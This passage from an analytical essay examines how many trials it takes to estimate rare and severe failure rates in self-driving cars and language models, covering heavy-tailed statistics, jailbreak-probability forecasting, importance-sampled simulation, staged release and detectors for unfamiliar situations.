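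Forecasts can also fail when the test prompts are similar to real ones on average. Suppose the earlier example's forecast of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts is correct for the test distribution, but 2 in every 100,000 real prompts use a new jailbreak that always works. Almost no statistic would reveal the difference, yet the deployment has an 86% chance of containing the jailbreak, which would make the worst probability 100%. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a general version of this result. In their password game, testing only on the mildest kind of prompt and deploying on the others raised the typical forecast error from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000.

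Their analysis also suggests a partial remedy. If prompts above any given level of danger are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the tester can make the forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the example, this raises the forecast worst probability for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 6.5%. The adjustment doesn't help with a jailbreak that is absent from the test, or with attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

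Methods that need no access to a model's internals face the same difficulty. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 prompts. Their program generates prompts from a precisely defined random process, then focuses on increasingly extreme answers while tracking how rare they are. The estimates varied substantially with the random process used, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in real use.

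None of these studies compares a forecast with what happened in a real deployment. Jones and colleagues considered generating millions or billions of prompts too expensive, but they suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. A company could measure them for a random sample of each week's prompts, forecast the highest probability in a larger sample from the following week, and check the forecast against that sample. Repeated underestimates would show that users had found kinds of prompt that the test had missed.

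## How the tail changes the number of trials, compared across the cases

Researchers measured different quantities in different cases, so comparing their exponents doesn't show which systems are safer. The table lists what they counted, how far the data extend, and which testing question each result bears on. The letters a, b and s are the fault-rate, prompt and severity exponents.

| What researchers counted | Range of the data | Power law tested against rivals? | Exponent | Testing question |
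|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare road situations | Imaginary fleets only | No | None | Find-and-fix |
| Waymo disengagements | 528 in 51 months | Yes; level with three other models | Unsettled | Find-and-fix |
| Waymo crashes | 183 with injuries, 3 of them serious | No | s about 1.8, as an illustration | Total rate, average harm |
| Errors in predicting a car's acceleration | Human and automated cars on several continents | Yes, but the rivals had fixed shapes | 1.2 to 67 | None directly |
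| Faults in IBM products | Once in 1.58 years to once in 5,000 years | No, but the trend resembles a lognormal | a from 0.8 down to 0.15 | Find-and-fix |
| Bugs found by fuzzers | Mostly less than a hundredfold | No | a = 0 | Find-and-fix |
| Faults in Eiffel classes | About 2 million tests a session | Yes; another formula usually fit better | a = 0, resembling 0.2 | Find-and-fix |
| Fixes to the Linux kernel | Code aged 30 days to 11 years | No | a near 0 | Find-and-fix |
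| Prompts that resist jailbreaks | 1 to 10,000 attempts | No; a Beta distribution passed 9 of 12 tests of fit | b from 0.15 to 1.44 | Forecasting |
| Prompts most likely to cause harm | Up to 1,000 test prompts, 90,000 in deployment | Yes, but on unequal terms | Varies with the behaviour | Forecasting |
| Factual errors of language models | Severity from 0 to 4 | Yes; neither it nor a lognormal fit best | None | Average harm |

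A power law has not outperformed a lognormal in a fair comparison in any of these cases. The IBM figures cover the widest range of fault rates, a factor of about 3,000, and no single exponent fits them. The kernel's exponent was steadier, but the ages cover only a factor of about 130, and new search tools changed the discovery rate within months. A tester therefore has to plan without knowing the exponent, and the consequences of a wrong guess depend on the purpose of the test.

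### Four questions and their budgets

The next table compares mild and heavy tails for four common purposes. A system can have a mild tail in one respect and a heavy one in another, because a and s are unrelated.

| Purpose of the test | Mild tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the total failure rate is below r | 3/r trials | 3/r trials |
| Cut the failure rate tenfold by repairs | 10 times as much testing (a = 0) | 100,000 times as much (a = 0.8) |
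| Forecast the worst loss among 1,000 times as many failures, to within a factor of two | 23 failures (s = 3) | 220 failures (s = 1.2) |
| Halve the error in an estimate of average harm | 4 times as many failures (s above 2) | 64 times as many (s = 1.2) |

The tail doesn't affect the zero-failure bound, and it affects find-and-fix testing the most. A company that assumes a = 0 will expect ten times as much testing to cut its failure rate tenfold, but if a is really 0.5, the rate will fall only about threefold.

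The figures for the worst loss follow from the severity power law. Among n failures, the largest loss is typically about n^(1/s) times the smallest. A thousand times as many failures therefore make the worst loss about 10 times as large if s is 3, and 316 times as large if s is 1.2. The tester has to estimate s from k failures, with a relative error of about 1/√k. This gives the logarithm of the forecast a standard error of

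ln(1000k) / (s√k),

which falls to ln 2, a factor of two, at the numbers of failures in the table.

These numbers of trials are small because they assume the same power law holds far beyond the data. Without that assumption, the test must be as large as the deployment. Even if the tester knew s exactly, chance would typically make the actual worst loss differ from the forecast by a factor of about three at s = 1.2. For harmful answers from language models, where testers forecast probabilities rather than losses, tests with 1,000 prompts gave forecasts that were typically off by a factor of 20.

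### Why average harm is hard to estimate

An insurer or a regulator may care more about the average harm a system does per mile or per answer than about how often it fails. The average harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average severity of a failure. If we measure severity X in units of the mildest failure, the power law is P(X > x) = x^(−s), and the average severity is s/(s − 1). This is 3 when s is 1.5 and 6 when s is 1.2.

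When s is between 1 and 2, this average exists but the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error, σ/√n, has no meaning. The size of the error comes from the failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Failures worse than some level m contribute a share m^(−(s−1)) of the average harm. In a sample of n failures, the worst is typically about n^(1/s), so the share of the harm that lies beyond it is

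(n^(1/s))^(−(s−1)) = n^(−(1−1/s)).

The error of the sample average shrinks at the same rate. Sums of such losses come to resemble stable distributions. For these distributions, the average distance between a sum of n values and its expected value grows as n^(1/s) (Taleb, 2018, *How Much Data Do You Need?*). Dividing by n gives the error of the average.

| Severity exponent s | Failures needed to halve the error | Failures needed to cut it tenfold |
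|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as many | 100 billion times as many |
| 1.2 | 64 times as many | 1 million times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.8 | 4.8 times as many | 180 times as many |
| Above 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |

With s = 1.2, failures more harmful than the worst one typically seen among 1,000 failures account for 32% of all harm. With a million failures, the share is still 10%.

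Most tests will underestimate the average harm. In half of all samples of 1,000 failures with s = 1.2, no failure is more than 429 times as bad as the mildest. Those samples give an average severity of about 4.2, which is about 30% below the true value of 6. The other half average 7.8, because a few of them contain an enormous loss. A company that has been lucky so far will therefore underestimate its average harm, and it won't be able to detect the mistake from its own data.

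Ordinary confidence intervals don't help, because they assume roughly Gaussian error. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, sums of values with a tail exponent below 2 converge to a Lévy distribution, which also has a heavy tail. Even when the variance is finite, sums can be slow to converge to a Gaussian. In the book's example with an exponent of 3, the sum of a million values follows the Gaussian only within three or four standard deviations of the average.

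Each of these failures may take many trials to produce. The illustrative severity exponent for Waymo was 1.8, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.5. At 1.8, halving the error in the estimated average harm of Waymo's injury crashes would take 4.8 times as many crashes as it has had, or about 1.3 billion miles of driving. At 1.3, it would take 5.5 billion miles.

A lognormal always has a finite variance, so halving the error eventually takes only four times as many failures. But the error can start out very large when σ is large. The relative standard error of a lognormal average is √((e^(σ²) − 1)/n), so reducing it to 10% takes 172 failures if σ is 1, about 5,400 if σ is 2, and 810,000 if σ is 3. Taleb argues that the old dispute over whether wealth follows a lognormal or a power law has little practical importance, because a lognormal with a large σ behaves much like a power law. That seems right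 for estimating an average, but the choice still matters for forecasts far beyond the data.

However, one of Taleb's numbers is too high. He calculates that a power law with an exponent of about 1.14, the popular "80/20" rule, requires over a billion more observations than a Gaussian for an equally stable average. His own definition implies that about a million observations would match 30 Gaussian ones, which is still far more than anyone will collect on serious accidents.

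### A test without failures needs a cap on losses

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail, but not on the average harm it causes. A chatbot that gives a million answers without a failure might still have a fault that appears once in 100 million answers and costs $10 billion each time. The average harm would be $100 per answer, yet the test would have a 99% chance of missing the fault. Making the fault ten times rarer and ten times as costly leaves the average unchanged but makes the fault even harder to detect, so no finite test can rule out every such combination.

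If no failure can cost more than L, the zero-failure bound gives

average harm per trial ≤ 3L/N.

With a cap of $10 million, the million clean answers show that the average harm is below $30 per answer. Lowering that bound to one cent would take 3 billion clean answers. A test with some failures has the same weakness, because it could still miss a rare and enormous loss.

A cap on losses also makes the average easier to estimate. With s = 1.2 and no loss above 1,000 times the mildest, about 2,700 failures give a standard error of 10%. Without the cap, even after a million failures, a tenth of the harm would still come from failures worse than the worst one typically seen. The tester is relying on the cap in place of data on those failures, so needs good grounds for it. A spending limit that a bank enforces on an AI agent's account caps what the agent can lose through that account. An insurance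 policy's limit caps the insurer's loss but not the harm to the public.

### Simulated traffic with more danger in it

Simulators can reduce the number of trials needed by making dangerous situations more frequent than they are on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues use importance sampling, which other researchers later applied to harmful answers. The simulated cars around the test car usually behave like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments one of them becomes more likely to do something dangerous. The researchers then weight each crash to correct for the added danger. If a driver would naturally cut in dangerously once in 10,000 such moments and the simulator makes this happen once in 10, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

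A neural network learns which manoeuvres to make more likely, and when. Almost all driving is uneventful and the network learns nothing from it, so Feng and colleagues trained it only on moments when a crash was possible. This removed 99.8% of the time steps in their basic experiment, on a two-lane highway.

The following table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate with a 30% margin of error.

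| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

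In the basic experiment, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic as in natural traffic, but the speed-up was only a tenth of that. The target precision takes about 30 crashes in natural traffic but took roughly 290 in the altered traffic, because a few of those crashes had much larger weights than the rest.

The basic result is well supported, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in simulated natural traffic and the two methods agreed on the rates of different types of crash. The track results are less certain, since nobody could drive 25 million real test runs to check them. With only 156 tests, a rare type of crash with a large weight might not appear, and the estimate would then look more precise than it was.

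"Unbiased" in this work means that altered traffic gives the same answer as the natural simulated traffic. The researchers modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather or most other conditions, so a flooded road would never have appeared. The speed-up therefore applies only to dangers that the simulator includes. If 30% of real crashes have causes that it leaves out, the estimate will be 30% too low however many tests the researchers run.

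Making known dangers realistic is also difficult. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) produce crashes by making simulated drivers occasionally overlook one of the six nearest road users. They adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles official records, assuming that each type of error causes crashes in proportion to its frequency. They acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they repeat the adjustment in steps.

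The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence because the team had tuned the simulator to crash data. The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may react differently to a robotaxi.

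The team then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, over about 3,500 simulated laps. It crashed once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. A program this unsafe doesn't need accelerated testing, because it would have 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles of natural simulated traffic. A car as safe as a human driver would take 10 million miles to have that many. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a good robotaxi. The team also gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so it could not crash by failing to detect one.

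The laps did reveal a previously unknown fault. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a certain position relative to the Autoware car, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Its developers have since fixed this.

The roundabout fault casts doubt on another part of the same programme, a sort of driving test of 14 basic skills, of which Autoware passed six. To certify a skill from a few dozen cases, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This assumption greatly reduces the number of trials needed, but it rules out failures like the roundabout fault. They also tested a Tesla on five cases in each of two scenarios, and it passed them all. If the five cases in a scenario were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only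 that the car fails less than 45% of the time in that scenario. Liu and colleagues present the Tesla runs as a demonstration of the procedure, not as a full test.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes biases in how existing simulations represent drivers' behaviour, vehicles' motion and the mix of situations, and proposes using real crashes as a guide. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one broad kind of measure, such as what the sensors detect and how the car behaves. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a simulator more benign than reality creates false confidence, while one with unrealistic failures leads engineers to work on problems that don't exist.

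In practice, real driving can check a simulator only for common events. If the cars have the same crash and death rates as human drivers, checking the simulator's crash rate with the same 30% margin of error takes about 10 million miles, and checking its death rate takes 2.8 billion. For deaths, the savings from simulation depend on the assumption that the simulator's death rate is accurate, and hardly anyone has driven enough miles to test that.

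### Staged release

A company can also gather evidence by releasing a system in stages, using each stage to decide whether the next is safe enough. The company still needs the 275 million miles, but most of them can be useful service instead of testing, and releasing in stages limits the harm along the way.

Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a serious failure, and the next stage will add m miles. The zero-failure bound implies that the company should expect at most 3m/N serious failures in that stage. The limit is three if each stage doubles the total mileage, and 0.3 if each adds a tenth. Growing from 1 million miles to 275 million takes nine stages if the mileage doubles each time, or 59 if it grows by a tenth. The main drawback of the smaller stages is the time they take, because the company has to review the results 59 times.

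*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) treats this trade-off as a decision problem in which a manufacturer chooses every quarter how many tests to run. The manufacturer's belief about the rate of hazardous events is a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which become α + k and β + n after k events in n tests. If the manufacturer starts with very little knowledge, represented by α = 1 and β close to zero, it needs about 3/r tests without an event to be 95% sure that the rate is below r. This is the same number as the zero-failure bound gives.

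The manufacturer gains η points for demonstrating safety and loses 1 − η points for each hazardous event. It should therefore never plan so many tests in one quarter that it expects more than η/(1 − η) events, which is nine when η = 0.9. Morton and colleagues count every event equally, which works for minor crashes. If severity has a heavy tail, the penalty should depend on average harm, which can't be estimated well from a few early stages.

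California requires companies to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a commercial service. According to Inside Global Tech, driverless commercial service requires a total of 100,000 test miles for light vehicles and 1 million for heavy ones, including 200,000 in California. Some changes to a permit, even to the days of operation, require additional miles. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first permits to test heavy trucks to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

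Even a million miles without a crash would only put an upper bound of 3 per million miles on the crash rate, which equals the Michigan rate for human drivers. It would provide little evidence about deaths. The rules therefore depend heavily on the company's written safety case and on the state's power to intervene later.

The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operation in bad weather. Fleet limits reduce the number of failures. Speed limits also reduce the worst possible loss, which lowers the bound 3L/N without any more driving. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), after robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).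 The ban also stops Waymo from gathering evidence on those freeways that a repair has worked, so that evidence would have to come from simulation, test tracks or other states.

Chatbots can accumulate trials much faster. Releasing a new model to 1% of ChatGPT's traffic would produce about 25 million answers in a day. If one answer in a million were harmful, there would be about 25 harmful answers that day, compared with 2,500 if all traffic used the new model. Finding those 25 would be difficult, because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would also raise about 25,000 false alarms for people to sort through.

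Staged release replaces testing before deployment with the assumption that early failures will be noticeable, tolerable and similar to later ones. This assumption is reasonable for minor crashes, but it fails for weaknesses that appear only in a large fleet, as in the San Francisco power cut, and for attackers who wait until a model is widely available. Staged release is also a poor way to learn about losses so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

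### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A system could recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation and slow down, refuse or ask for help, instead of relying on testers to find every rare fault in advance. A detector that prevents 90% of failures cuts the failure rate tenfold whatever the value of a. Achieving the same reduction through repairs alone would take 100 times as much testing at a = 0.5.

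Testing the detector also takes far fewer miles. If it catches 29 surprises in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of all surprises. In Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, this test would take 29 million miles, compared with 230 billion to achieve the same improvement by repairs. Showing that the detector catches at least 99% would take 299 surprises in a row. Engineers could avoid this driving by staging surprises on a test track, but they would have to assume that the detector handles real surprises as well as staged ones.

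The test must also use surprises that the driving software would get wrong. A detector might recognise 99% of all unusual scenes but only half of those in which the software fails, and the average would hide this weakness. The detector is more likely to have this weakness if it and the software learned from the same data. They could then fail together, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to do.

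False alarms are another problem. If the detector wrongly alerts remote staff once every 1,000 miles and real surprises occur once every million miles, staff will handle 1,000 false alarms for every real one. They may become careless or too busy to respond.
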